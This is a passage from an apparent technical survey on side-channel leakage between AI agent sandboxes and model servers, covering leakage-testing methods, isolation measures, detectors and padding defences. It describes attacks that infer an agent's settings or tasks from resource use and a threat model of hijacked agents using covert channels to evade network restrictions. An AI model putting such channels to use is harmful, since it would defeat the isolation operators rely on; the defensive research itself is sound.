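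Some of the highly controlled systems had isolated cores, fixed processor speeds and background services switched off. Most of the unfair comparisons were between a new attack's figures and older figures obtained on different hardware or under different assumptions. That is a reason not to rank the attacks on agents and language models by accuracy alone.

A flaw of this kind means the paper lacks evidence, but the attack may still work. The reviewers also had to judge what each paper needed to show, though they gave papers the benefit of the doubt and a second researcher checked every assessment. The reviewers recommend reporting the smallest unit an attack can distinguish and how often it can take a reading, because these figures apply better to new targets than success against one old encryption program does. The reviewed papers predate most attacks on language models, and the review did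 not cover agents.

### Controls to look for

Researchers can check a classifier by shuffling the labels, so that each recording has a random "secret", and training it again. Its accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, a flaw in the test is probably leaking information about the answers. When Fu and colleagues classified expert use directly, they got 98.33% with the real labels and 50.28% with shuffled ones.

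Shuffling the labels does not detect every problem. If researchers recorded one setting in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a classifier could learn to tell them apart by the machine's temperature, and shuffling would remove that pattern along with the real one. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) calls such misleading patterns spurious correlations. Researchers can address this by recording the settings in random order, as Fu and colleagues did. In their main study, the correlation between the setting and its position in the order was only 0.003.

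An observer on separate hardware helps show where the signal comes from. It should run the same program at the same time, without sharing the component under study. On PolicySniff's live server, the observer on another GPU did no better than guessing. The result was less clear in one of the memory replays, where an observer that shared a switch with the replayed traffic identified 77.22% of the settings and one that bypassed the switch identified 56.67% (interval 52.22% to 60.56%). The second score is slightly above chance, so a small part of the signal may have travelled by another route.

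Researchers should also fix their predictions before they see the labels. Otherwise they can adjust a threshold or discard awkward recordings until the score improves, often without realising that they are using the answers. Arp and colleagues examined 30 prominent papers that applied machine learning to security and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in each. Fu and colleagues made their predictions in a sandbox that did not contain the labels, and recorded a hash of the predictions so that any later change could be detected. They did not count an earlier experiment as blind evidence, because someone could have reconstructed its labels from a number stored with the code.

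Finally, a study should measure how much the attack slows the victim down under the same settings that produced the reported accuracy. Pairing the accuracy from aggressive measurement with the slowdown from gentle measurement is misleading. A study should also account for cases in which the attacker gives no answer. Fu and colleagues count these as errors, so an attack can't score well by answering only the easy cases.

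### A leakage test for operators

An operator can run a similar experiment on its own service, using test accounts and invented data:

1. Choose a secret with two possible values, such as an approval setting or which of two test suites a repository contains. Write many tasks in two versions that differ only in the secret, keeping the length of the prompt and the size of the files the same.
2. Run both versions of each task several times in random order. Let the agent choose its own steps, and keep a normal mix of other work on the machine.
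3. From an ordinary customer's sandbox, record what a neighbour could observe, such as machine-wide counters, the speed of file reads and the time its own computations take. Run some tasks without the observer to measure the slowdown it causes.
4. Train a classifier on some of the tasks and test it on the rest, with all runs of a task on the same side of the split. To simulate an attacker who knows the exact task, train on early runs of each task and test on later ones.
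5. Compare the classifier's score with chance.

*F-BLEAU* (2019), a method for estimating leaks, defines chance as the result of always guessing the secret's most common value. Gupta and colleagues count it as a leak if a classifier does significantly better than that. A simple check is to swap the two labels for every run of some randomly chosen tasks, then train and test the classifier again. Repeating this many times shows how often luck alone produces a score as high as the real one.

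The number of tasks matters more than the number of runs. Guessing between two equally common values is right at least 59% of the time in about 4% of tests with 100 independent decisions. An operator needs roughly 600 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting that a classifier with 55% accuracy does better than guessing.

If the operator instead compares the timings directly, it has to allow for the effect of one measurement on the next, because a run can change what is in the caches or how fast the processor is running (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025, *SILENT*). An earlier tool had reported a leak in the encryption library mbedTLS that researchers could not find in its code. Dunsche and colleagues found that successive measurements were strongly correlated, which had probably caused a false alarm. Their test allows for this correlation and can estimate from a few initial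 measurements how many more are needed. It also lets the user set in advance the smallest difference that matters. For example, it flagged a known leak of about 20 processor cycles when this threshold was one cycle, but not when it was 100 nanoseconds.

A score near chance may only mean that the classifier was poor. To check, the operator can repeat the test with the host's detailed records for each sandbox, which should make any difference easier to find. If the classifier beats chance with the neighbour's recordings, the operator can apply the precision formula to the two measured error rates and the share of its own customers who have the setting.

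## Which isolation measures close which channel, and at what cost?

Only a separate physical machine closes every channel between neighbouring customers, and it is usually the most expensive measure. The other measures each address one or two channels, so an operator has to combine them. Their overheads are hard to compare. For example, engineers have published exact start-up times for microVMs but often say only that dividing a cache reduces performance.

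### Why resource limits don't hide use

Most operators limit how much processor time and memory a sandbox can use, usually through Linux control groups. These limits keep one customer from taking resources the others need, but a sandbox's use can still vary below its limit. For example, the agent that worked on pydicom used 264 MB of memory on average and 4,060 MB at its peak, so a limit of 4,096 MB would have left that trace unchanged.

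A processor limit can flatten a burst, but the burst then lasts longer. If a test suite needs $W$ seconds of processor time and the sandbox may use at most $c$ processors, the tests take at least

$$t = \frac{W}{c}$$

seconds. A job that needs 20 processor-seconds runs for at least 10 seconds on two processors and 20 seconds on one. An observer who knows the limit can work out the same $W$ from the duration.

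Operators can also give sandboxes relative shares of processor time, which apply only when several sandboxes need the processor at once. Two sandboxes with equal shares each get half of a busy processor, but either can use all of it while the other is idle. Code that runs constantly in one sandbox therefore slows to half speed whenever the other is busy, and can detect that activity by measuring its own speed. Fixed reservations prevent this if the host has enough processors for every sandbox to reach its limit at once, but the operator then can't let other sandboxes use idle capacity.

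Fixed reservations of processor time and memory still leave other hardware shared. *PROBE+DETECT+MITIGATE (PDM)*, by Daneshmand, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues, points out that customers on one host share the last-level cache whether they are separated by control groups or each have a Firecracker microVM.

### Hiding the host's counters

The measure with the least overhead is to stop sandboxes from reading figures about the whole machine. An operator can block files such as `/proc/diskstats`, or replace them with versions that describe only the sandbox. This takes some configuration but hardly any computing power, and it would stop most of the leaks that Andronchik and Lokhmakov found in Daytona's containers. Replacing a file is usually better than blocking it, because some build tools read the amount of memory to decide how many jobs to run at once.

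Processors also have performance counters, which count events such as cache misses. According to Daneshmand and colleagues, Amazon's cloud offers these only on dedicated instances, where no other customer uses the machine. On shared machines, customers and their agents therefore can't use the counters to tune software for speed.

Hiding counters leaves every timing channel open. A neighbour can still time its file reads and its own computations.

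### A kernel for each sandbox

Userspace kernels and microVMs generate their own system statistics, so they close most counter leaks without the operator having to list which files to hide. They also make it harder for code to break out of the sandbox, which is the main reason operators use them.

gVisor's cost depends on the program. It intercepts most system calls, which adds overhead, as Abudraham and colleagues note. A package installation that opens thousands of small files should therefore slow down more than a long calculation. The page cache still leaks through gVisor.

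MicroVMs start quickly and add little memory overhead. The paper by Firecracker's developers reports an overhead of less than 5 MB, a start-up time below 125 milliseconds and up to 150 new microVMs per second on one host. These figures are several years old and assume a minimal guest kernel, but the overhead and start-up time are small next to an agent's own needs. The coding agents that Zheng and colleagues measured used about 185 MB before they ran anything heavy, and their runs lasted minutes. Memory that a microVM has used and no longer needs may be a larger overhead, because the host doesn't automatically get it back. A single 4 GB burst can tie up 4 GB until the operator reclaims it or the sandbox ends.

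A separate kernel does little to close channels through shared hardware. Amazon's engineers wrote that Firecracker's isolation would protect functions on the same machine against risks including covert channels. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) tested this and found that Firecracker itself adds no defences against attacks on the processor's internal state, and relies instead on the host and guest Linux kernels and on processor updates. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that test agents in separate virtual machines on shared hosts could exchange data through hardware timing.

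Firecracker's guidance for production hosts therefore covers the machine beneath the microVM. *prod host setup*, a version of that guidance, tells operators to turn off simultaneous multithreading and the merging of identical memory pages. Operators should also check for kernel page-table isolation, which stops programs from using the Meltdown processor flaw to read most of the kernel's memory. Manwaring's change *docs: Add back guidance to disable SMT* restored the multithreading advice after it had disappeared from the guide. The guide assumes that customers run arbitrary code and that each Firecracker process serves only one customer.

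Agent-sandbox providers say much less about hardware than about kernels. *SideKernel* lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the services that use microVMs, but a search in late 2026 found no provider that states whether its customers share cores, caches or a host page cache. Amazon does describe this for its EC2 virtual machines. Each gets its own L1 and L2 caches, the small caches inside a core, according to the Amazon design document that Daneshmand and colleagues cite. A sandbox company that rents one large EC2 machine gets that separation from Amazon's other customers, but still has to separate its own customers from each other inside the machine.

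### Private storage and unmerged memory

To close the page-cache channel, an operator has to stop one sandbox's reads from loading data for another. The experiments on storage paths by Abudraham and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. The host can bypass its own cache for the sandboxes' disks (direct I/O), or give each sandbox its own block device, which the host caches separately. Operators have to choose one of these deliberately, because QEMU's default setting, "writeback", uses the host's cache.

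With direct I/O, each microVM has to read a file from disk the first time it needs it, even if another microVM has just read the same file. In measurements by Neela and colleagues, reading a page from disk took about 54 times as long as reading it from memory. After the first read, the microVM normally has the page in its own cache, so direct I/O slows long sessions only slightly. The slowdown is greater for a service that starts a new microVM for every task. If 100 new microVMs each load the same 300 MB of tools, the disk has to deliver 30 GB instead of 300 MB.

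Containers can't easily use direct I/O in this way because they share the host kernel's cache. Their operator can instead give each customer a separate copy of the image, so the cached pages belong to different files. Most images in the study by Zheng and colleagues were 3 to 4 GB, so copies for 100 customers would need 300 to 400 GB of disk space, as well as more memory for the cache.

Private storage hides cache contents, but customers sharing a physical disk still slow each other down. One customer could notice another's large package installation because its own reads slow down.

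Virtual machines with private storage can still end up sharing memory. In memory deduplication, the host looks for pages with identical contents, keeps one copy, and lets several virtual machines use it. Linux calls this kernel same-page merging. When a virtual machine tries to change a merged page, the kernel first gives it a private copy.

When a virtual machine writes to a merged page, the host must first copy it, and an attacker can measure the delay. The attacker fills a page with a guess, gives the host time to merge it, and then writes to it. A slow write suggests that another machine had an identical page. All 4,096 bytes have to match, so the method works much better for known program files than for private text. Merged pages also give two virtual machines the shared memory that Flush+Reload needs.

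Turning merging off closes both routes. Daneshmand and colleagues describe the cost as higher memory use and lower performance, without figures. The memory cost is easy to estimate for a particular host. If $n$ sandboxes each hold $s$ megabytes of identical data, merging saves at most

$$(n-1)\,s.$$

Without merging, a host running 200 microVMs with 100 MB of identical data in each would need about 20 GB more memory. An operator can avoid part of this increase by using smaller images.

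An operator can undo this protection by starting many microVMs from one saved memory image. If the host maps the same file into all of them, they share its pages from the start, and a microVM gets its own copy of a page only when it writes to that page. To prevent this sharing, the operator would have to give each customer a separate copy of the image, which makes sandboxes slower to start.

### Keeping customers off the same core

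Simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which Intel calls Hyper-Threading, runs two programs on one core at the same time, where each can observe the other in more detail than it could from a different core. The attack in *Detokenization Leaks*, for example, requires sharing a core in this way.

Turning SMT off ends it completely. Flatcar, a Linux distribution for machines that run containers, warns that this can have a substantial performance impact and leaves SMT on by default. The loss depends on the work. Suppose two programs that share a core each run at a fraction $f$ of the speed they would reach alone. Together they do $2f$ times as much work as one program with the core to itself, so turning SMT off on a fully busy machine costs a share of

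$$1-\frac{1}{2f}$$

of its total output. At $f=0.6$ the loss is 17%, and at $f=0.75$ it is 33%. When half the cores are idle anyway, the loss may be close to zero. Agent sandboxes spend much of their time waiting for a model, so an operator who packs them loosely might hardly notice the change. Tight packing fills those idle periods with other customers' work, and then the cost returns.

Core scheduling is a compromise described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Core Scheduling*. The operator groups tasks that trust each other, such as all the virtual processors of one customer's microVMs. The kernel picks the highest-priority task for a core and then looks for another task from the same group to run beside it. If it finds none, it leaves the second logical core idle, even when another customer's work is waiting.

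The benefit depends on how many busy tasks each customer has. A customer who runs a parallel test suite can fill both halves of a core. If most customers run one single-threaded program each, the second half usually stays idle, and performance is about the same as with SMT off. It can even be worse, because coordinating the two halves takes time. According to the documentation, this may happen on a lightly loaded system, where there are at most half as many threads as logical processors. A host full of waiting agents could easily meet this condition, so an operator should measure both settings.

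Linux starts with all tasks in one trusted group, so core scheduling separates none of them until the operator creates more groups. Even then, it doesn't fully protect the kernel when the kernel runs on one hardware thread of a core and a customer's code runs on the other. For some processor flaws that let a program directly read the data of another program on the same core, turning SMT off is still the only full remedy, according to the documentation.

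Neither method keeps customers from taking turns on a core. Traces of one program can remain when the next one starts, as in Kalyanapu and colleagues' attack on the matrix unit. An operator can reserve whole cores for one customer for as long as a sandbox runs, but those cores sit idle whenever the agent waits for its model. Even then, programs on different cores share the last-level cache and the path to memory.

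### Dividing caches and GPUs

Some processors let the operator partition the last-level cache by reserving some of the places in each cache set for particular customers. A customer's data can then push out only lines in that customer's own part, which defeats Prime+Probe.

The number of places in each set limits how many customers can have their own part of the cache. A cache with 12 places per set can be split into at most 12 exclusive parts, each with a twelfth of the capacity. That may suit a host with a few large customers, but one with 100 sandboxes would have to put several customers in each part, where they could again observe one another. Daneshmand and colleagues say that partitioning reduces performance. The loss should be largest for programs whose data fit in the whole cache but not in their part of it.

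Cache partitioning usually controls where a processor core can place new data, not which cached data it can read. Flush+Reload can still work if two customers share memory, so the operator has to disable that sharing separately. The customers also share memory controllers, so a program that moves a lot of data slows its neighbour down. Some processors can also limit memory bandwidth, but a limit alone doesn't hide use below it. Researchers have designed caches that scramble which addresses compete for the same places, but these need new hardware.

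On GPUs, the operator can also use MIG to give each customer a separate instance. This stopped PolicySniff's observer on an A100 but not the signal that Gu and colleagues found on the newer H100. Each instance has a fixed size, so a busy customer can't use an idle customer's capacity, and a large model may not fit. If an agent calls a remote model, only the model server's operator can do this, because dividing the sandbox host's hardware doesn't isolate the model's GPU.

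### A machine per customer

A dedicated physical machine runs nobody else's programs, so none can read counters, time the caches or compete for memory. This also protects against hardware channels that researchers have not yet found, unlike measures aimed at a particular component.

The cloud operator can still measure the machine, and the model server may still share GPUs or stored prompt results between customers. Network traffic also leaves the machine as before. The customer's own sandboxes still share the machine's hardware, so if a malicious document from the internet takes over the agent in one sandbox, that agent can watch the others.

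Amazon charges extra for dedicated instances, and Daneshmand and colleagues note that customers of its serverless service Fargate can't get them. The main cost is usually unused capacity. Suppose a machine has room for 50 sandboxes and a customer needs one of them for two hours a day. That customer uses

$$\frac{1}{50}\times\frac{2}{24}=\frac{1}{600}$$

of the machine. A company that keeps 500 sandboxes busy, on the other hand, already fills ten such machines and gives up little by having them to itself.

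An operator can reduce the cost for small customers by giving each one a whole machine for a single session, then resetting it for the next customer. Each customer still leaves most of the machine unused, but only during the session rather than all day. Few services would do this by default, because they would lose the large throughput gains that Li and colleagues got from packing sandboxes tightly.

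### Detecting an attack instead

A customer who can't choose the hardware may still be able to notice an attack. At USENIX Security 2026, Daneshmand and colleagues presented a detector that works without the cloud provider's help. It runs as an extra thread inside the program it protects and repeatedly times access to the memory that holds a secret or the code that uses that secret.

The detector uses the attackers' own methods. It reads an address, waits, and reads it again. A slow second read suggests that someone has removed the data from the cache, as many cache attacks do. The detector also removes data itself and checks whether something has brought it back. That can reveal Spectre attacks, in which an attacker tricks the processor into reading secret data before checking whether the read is allowed.

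A quick classifier examines these timings and starts a countermeasure as soon as it detects a possible attack. A slower classifier then checks the alarm and can cancel the countermeasure. Against cache attacks, the detector makes extra memory accesses so that the attacker can't tell which ones matter. In a laboratory test, attackers who had recovered an encryption key without errors got 46% to 51% of its bits wrong once the countermeasure was fully active, about as many as they would by guessing. Against Spectre, the detector encrypts the secret in memory.

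| Measurement | Own test server | AWS Fargate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected by the quick classifier | At least 99.72% | At least 98.63% |
| False alarms from the quick classifier | At most 0.13% | At most 0.83% |
| False alarms from the slower classifier | At most 0.003% | At most 0.09% |

The countermeasure started after about 7 milliseconds. Without an attack, the detector slowed a standard set of processor benchmarks by at most 2.47%. It used roughly 35 to 43 MB of memory, which is little for a large server program but about a fifth of the 185 MB that a coding agent used at the start of its runs.

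The quick classifier makes about 100 decisions a second, so its false-alarm rate of 0.02%, measured over 12 hours without a known attack, meant a false alarm about every 50 seconds. This is tolerable because the slower classifier limits the effect of each false alarm to a brief slowdown. The encryption causes a much larger slowdown under a continuous attack and heavy load. It added about 5% to the running time of one cryptographic operation but made AES encryption nearly six times as slow.

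The researchers didn't test the detector against Prime+Probe on Fargate because the attack might have disturbed other customers, so the evidence for that attack comes only from their own server. An attacker can slow down to avoid detection. Detection of Flush+Reload by the quick classifier began to fall when the attack ran at 1/128 of its normal speed, and detection of one Spectre attack began to fall at 1/32. The detector can't currently detect attacks that use competition for a core's arithmetic units or its address-translation cache.

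The user has to mark where the secrets are before the detector can protect them. This works for an API key or an encryption library, but it fits an agent's task badly, because the task is revealed by which programs run and for how long, not by a few thousand bytes at known addresses. The detector can watch up to 512 KB, while a compiler's program file is often tens of megabytes. The detector might also miss a neighbour that only times its own work to see when the sandbox is busy, since this might not remove any marked data from the cache.

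Detectors run by the provider can monitor the whole machine, but some could mistake a coding agent's ordinary compilation for an attack. Daneshmand and colleagues rebuilt an earlier detector that looks for suspicious patterns in processor counters. It wrongly flagged the compiler benchmark gcc 68.2% of the time, because compiling causes so many cache misses. Their own detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.71% with gcc running, because it tracks what happens to the victim's data.

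### Which measure covers what

In the table, "yes" means the measure closes the channel when the operator applies it fully, "partly" means it helps only in some configurations or leaves a weaker signal, and a dash means it has little effect. "Own kernel" covers both gVisor and microVMs.

| Channel | Hidden counters | Own kernel | Private storage | No page merging | No shared cores | Divided cache | GPU instances | Own machine |
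|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-wide counters | Yes | Mostly | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Page-cache timing | – | Partly | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Flush+Reload on shared memory | – | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – | – | Yes |
| Competition inside a core | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Prime+Probe on the last-level cache | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Competition for main memory | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
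| Turns on a shared GPU | – | – | – | – | – | – | Partly | If it includes the GPU |
| Shared prompt results on a model server | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| The operator's own measurements | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The entries for Flush+Reload depend on how memory is shared. Containers need private storage because they share memory through common files. MicroVMs normally share memory only through page merging or a common saved memory image. "No shared cores" assumes that customers don't take turns on a core either. Turning off SMT alone would be rated only "partly" because customers could still take turns.

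No measure in the table covers the last two rows. The model server's operator can keep customers' stored prompt results separate, but even memory encryption doesn't hide resource use from a sandbox's operator.

### A personal computer

On a personal computer, the likely observer is another program the owner has installed, often running under the same user account as the agent. Such a program can usually open the agent's files directly, so a side channel gives it little extra. The owner should first run untrusted programs under a different account or in their own sandbox.

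Many people don't isolate their agents. In an informal survey for *SideKernel*, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The figure is only a rough indication, because the survey's 80 respondents came mostly from one researcher's own networks.

A microVM is a sensible choice here because it protects the owner's files from a hijacked agent and stops code inside it from reading figures about the owner's other programs. It protects the agent less from programs outside the virtual machine, which can still see how much memory and processor time the whole machine uses, though they no longer see each command as a separate process.

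An owner who runs the model locally risks exposing more, because several attacks recover text from a model's memory accesses. Making the model file unreadable to other accounts removes the shared memory that the attack by Gao and colleagues relies on, and has no drawback if no other account needs the file. Turning off SMT to stop an attacker who already has a program running on the computer would slow the whole machine. Most owners would do better to remove that program.

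### A company's internal agents

Employees of one company usually have less reason to spy on each other than strangers do, but their agents read emails, web pages and packages from outside, which could hijack them. The attacker to plan for is therefore a hijacked agent running next to one with access to more sensitive data. It might observe its neighbour, or two hijacked agents might use a covert channel to get around a network restriction.

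A microVM for each task, hidden counters and no page merging make a reasonable base. The company can then group work by sensitivity, giving agents that handle payroll or unreleased products their own hosts while ordinary coding agents share the rest. This costs far less than a machine per employee, because one department's agents can fill a host. Core scheduling can follow the same groups, letting agents share cores only within their own group. Page-cache leaks inside a group probably matter little, so the company can keep the faster shared storage there.

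Two measures apply outside the sandboxes. If all employees share one account with a model provider, the company should ask the provider for separate prompt caches within that account. It should also restrict who can read its monitoring records, because a dashboard that lists the duration and peak memory of every command gives an employee better data than any of the cache attacks would.

### A public service that runs strangers' code

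A public service has to assume that some customers are attackers who can run any program they like. Firecracker's guidance addresses this case, so it is a sensible minimum: a microVM for each customer, SMT off and no page merging. Where processor time is scarce, the operator could leave SMT on and use core scheduling with a separate group for each customer, if it accepts the remaining gaps. The operator should also use direct I/O or separate block devices, and avoid mapping one saved memory image into different customers' microVMs.

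Shao and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit a scheduler's placement preferences to reach the victim's machine. A scheduler that chooses at random among a larger group of hosts makes a particular victim harder to reach, but it also causes more downloads and slower starts.

Dividing the last-level cache among hundreds of small sandboxes isn't practical, and none of these settings removes competition for main memory. A neighbour could therefore still learn roughly when another sandbox is busy. That risk is probably acceptable for many coding tasks, because no one has shown they can recover much from such a signal. Customers whose working hours or choice of tools are sensitive should be able to buy a dedicated host, and the service should state plainly which hardware everyone else shares.

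## Can an agent's resource use be made to look the same whatever it does?

An operator could in principle make every agent's resource use look the same, but doing this for a whole agent usually takes too many resources. For the most extreme task that Zheng and colleagues measured, the operator would have to hold about 15 times the task's average memory use. Rounding resource use to a few levels takes far fewer resources and leaks a limited amount of information. If the secret is a single setting, the operator may be able to keep it out of the observable computation entirely.

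### Constant-time code

Encryption programmers already solve this problem on a small scale by writing constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on the secret. For example, the code may read every entry of a table and keep only the one it needs, so its memory accesses are the same for every key.

A related rule covers the total amount of a resource that a program uses. If $R(p,s)$ is the program's use with public input $p$ and secret $s$, the rule is

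$$R(p,s)=R(p,s') \quad\text{for all secrets } s \text{ and } s'.$$

*Formalization of security* (2026) classes this as a form of noninterference, which requires that changing a secret changes nothing an outsider can observe. *Verifying and Synthesizing Constant-Resource Implementations with Types* (2018) describes how to calculate lower and upper bounds on a program's resource use, and how to turn some leaky programs into constant-resource ones. If a program takes between $l$ and $u$ steps, an observer who sees only the total can distinguish at most $u-l+1$ cases, so the bounds limit the leak to $\log_2(u-l+1)$ bits. For example, a program that takes between 100 and 103 steps reveals at most 2 bits per run.

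Rewriting all of an agent's tools this way would not be enough, because the agent would still choose which ones to run based partly on private files. An installation followed by three test runs would look different from a text search.

### Padding to the worst case

The operator can pad the tools' resource use instead of rewriting them. One way is to hold each result until a fixed time has passed. In Hong's measurements, failed package installations typically ended about a second sooner than successful ones. If the sandbox returned every result after five seconds, someone who saw only when each call ended could no longer tell most failures from successes. But a typical successful installation also used about 1.0 seconds of processor time, compared with 0.8 for a failed one, and a neighbour timing its own work might notice the difference. To hide that, the sandbox would also have to do dummy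 work.

Whole runs are harder to pad because nobody knows in advance how long they will take. The three attempts at the dvc issue took 294 seconds on average. Padding them all to the length of the longest, 402 seconds, would have made them 37% longer on average, and a later attempt that took 500 seconds would still have stood out.

Memory is more expensive to pad. The agent working on pydicom peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB, so a constant allocation at the peak would leave

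$$1-\frac{264}{4060}\approx 93\%$$

of the memory unused on average. To make tasks look alike, the operator would have to give every other task the same 4,060 MB. The streamlink task would use only 7% of that even at its peak.

Zheng and colleagues estimate that reserving 2 to 4 GB per sandbox would limit their 128 GB machine to 32 to 64 agents, which would use less than 36% of its processor capacity. Li and colleagues measured similarly low use when they reserved each task's full allowance of processors and memory. During one set of scientific tasks, the host used an average of 23% of its processor capacity over six hours and never more than a fifth of its memory.

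### Reserved memory and used memory

Even this expensive reservation would hide little by itself, because the counters record how much memory the sandbox uses, not how much is reserved for it. According to Li and colleagues, the sandbox provider E2B assigns physical memory only when a program first accesses it. A sandbox with a 4 GB allowance can therefore still show a jump in memory use when its tests start.

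To hide the jump, the sandbox would have to fill its whole memory allowance at the start and keep it filled. Filling it with zeros wouldn't work if the host merges or compresses identical pages. Filling memory in advance should also keep the operator of a confidential virtual machine from seeing requests for new memory during the run.

Processor use would still vary. The coding agents that Zheng and colleagues studied averaged at most about 13% of one core, with peaks above 175%. Holding processor use at that peak would mean that more than 90% of the work was dummy work, which uses electricity and takes processor time from other customers. Traffic to main memory would also need padding, because Li and colleagues found no ready-made way to isolate memory bandwidth between sandboxes. Unless the agent has a dedicated machine, padding only one resource leaves the others observable.

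### A few size classes

A less wasteful scheme rounds each task's memory up to one of a few size classes. With $k$ classes, a task's class reveals at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so four classes reveal at most 2 bits. The average per task is lower if most tasks fall into one class. The shares of tasks in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Constant allocation | Share of tasks | Information from seeing this class |
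|---|---|---|
| 512 MB | 80% | 0.3 bits |
| 1,024 MB | 12% | 3.1 bits |
| 2,048 MB | 6% | 4.1 bits |
| 4,096 MB | 2% | 5.6 bits |

The average leak is 0.98 bits per task, and the average allocation is 737 MB, less than a fifth of the 4,096 MB each task would get if there were only one class. The leak is worst for tasks in the largest class. Only 2% of tasks are in that class, so an observer who sees it can rule out the other 98%.

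An observer can also still distinguish tasks that fall into different classes. Pydicom would need the largest class and streamlink the smallest, so an observer who knew that the repository was one of those two could tell which it was from the class alone.

The sandbox must also keep its class for the whole task. If it starts at 512 MB and moves to a larger class when the tests begin, the observer learns when testing started. If the operator chooses the class based on earlier runs of the same repository, the observer can see the class from the start, even in a run that never reaches the expected peak.

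### Noise and batching

Adding random amounts to the trace costs less than making it constant, but an observer can average the noise away. Suppose two test suites differ by $d$ in memory use, and the operator adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each run. After averaging $n$ runs, an observer who knows both typical values guesses correctly with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right),$$

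where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If the difference is 100 MB and the noise is 200 MB, one run gives 60% accuracy, 16 runs give 84%, and 64 runs give 98%. Agents often supply the repetition themselves. One of the agents that Zheng and colleagues recorded ran the same test command 56 times in a row.

Real padding is even easier to remove, because a sandbox can add to the memory a program needs but can't reduce it. The observer can therefore use the smallest reading instead of the average. If the operator adds a random amount between 0 and 500 MB, the smallest of 49 readings is on average only 10 MB above the true value.

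The operator could prevent both methods by choosing one random amount per repository and reusing it every time. But a reused amount could help an observer recognise the repository later.

The best measurements of noise and batching come from network traffic. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against their attack on encrypted conversations. They measured the attack's success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% when the attacker finds every target without a false alarm. The figures below are for GPT-4o mini, which was highly vulnerable and hard to protect with these defences.

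| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Text of random length added to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% |
| Five tokens sent together | 98.2% | 94.8% |

Batching worked much better for most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tested, where grouping five or more tokens removed most of the risk. The fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think the random text probably keeps the attack from being a practical risk for now. Their attack kept improving as they collected more training data, so a defence that looks adequate against an attack trained on a small dataset may be inadequate against one trained on more data.

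An operator could start an agent's tool calls only at fixed times. Part of the software for this already exists in the proxy built by Li and colleagues, which holds back a model's reply until the host has room for the requested tool. With start times 10 seconds apart, each call would wait 5 seconds on average, so 40 calls would add more than three minutes to a run. The schedule would hide the exact moment the model finished thinking, but not how long the tool ran or how much memory it used.

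### Padding a model's activity

Fu and colleagues tested constant padding in the circuit-board replays where a classifier inferred the approval setting from the board's power consumption. They reduced each recording to 144 numbers, four for each of the model's 36 layers, and switched on more or less of the board's circuitry in each of 144 time slots. In the padded version, the board was equally active in every slot.

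| Version | Accuracy from one request | Accuracy from five averaged requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.94% | 87.50% |
| Same total activity, spread evenly | 51.39% | 52.78% |
| Padded | 50.83% | 52.78% |

Averaging helped the attacker with the unchanged replay but hardly at all with the padded one, which is the advantage of constant padding over noise. Padding increased the number of active cycles by 107.87% in the first of two test series and 107.72% in the second. It didn't make the replay longer, but it raised a rough measure of energy use by about 70%.

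Spreading the activity evenly worked about as well in this test. A real model's activity can't be spread as freely, because each layer depends on the results of the one before it.

Near-chance accuracy in such a small test doesn't rule out a leak. The averaged results rest on 72 decisions from 12 repositories. Even if all 72 were independent, the 95% range around 52.78% would run from about 41% to 64%. The researchers also used one fixed classifier throughout the experiment, and an attacker who adapted to the padding might do better. Most importantly, the board replayed a summary instead of running the model. On a real GPU, the server would have to run unneeded experts or idle in a way that looked like work, and nobody has measured how much overhead that would add.

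### Taking the secret out of the computation

For the approval setting, Fu and colleagues also tried removing the rule from the prompt and telling the model always to propose the action. A trusted program, the broker, then applied the rule and decided whether to go ahead or ask the user. The model received the same text and produced the same tokens under both settings, so the setting could no longer affect which experts ran. This breaks the chain from secret to guess at the link between the secret and the activity.

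With the rule in the prompt, the attacker on the same GPU identified the setting with 95.83% accuracy. With the broker, accuracy fell to 37.50%. That is below the 50% expected from guessing mainly because Fu and colleagues counted missing answers as errors. The attacker gave an answer in 79.17% of cases and was right in 47.37% of those. The broker also made the prescribed decision in all 48 cases the researchers checked.

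This is more convincing than the padding result because there is a clear reason why the GPU activity should be the same, whatever classifier the attacker uses. It also avoids dummy work. But in the study, the broker received reliable labels for each action, such as "deletion" and "not approved". A broker for a general coding agent would have to work out what a shell command does and whether the user has allowed it. Some commands run scripts whose effects aren't visible in the command itself, so this could be the hardest part of the system to build.

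The experiment also covered only the model's GPU use, not the broker's own processor use or what happened after the decision. If one agent deletes files at once while another waits for a person, a neighbour of the sandbox might tell them apart by the pause. The broker also can't hide a task in the same way, because the agent has to work on it.

### Controllers that adapt to each tool call

Padding keeps resource use constant, whereas much recent work on agent sandboxes saves money by continually adjusting resources. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes a platform for training agents, treats memory sharing and reclamation as important requirements because idle sandboxes would otherwise hold memory that others could use.

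Hong's controller adjusts memory in steps of 100 milliseconds. It protects a sandbox's memory during a tool call and releases some of it to neighbouring sandboxes while the sandbox waits for its model. A neighbour that detected the changes in its own available memory might be able to follow another sandbox's tool calls. The controller delays some changes to avoid switching back and forth, which would make the shortest calls harder to detect.

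The controller that Zheng and colleagues propose can make tool calls easier or harder to observe, depending on which sandbox the attacker has. It slows low-priority sandboxes when a high-priority one runs short of memory, which it did 239 times in a test with three sandboxes. Code in a low-priority sandbox could time those delays and learn when the high-priority one was short of memory. In another test, the controller cut the latency of the high-priority sandbox's slowest memory requests by 29%, so code there could detect less of what the other sandboxes were doing.

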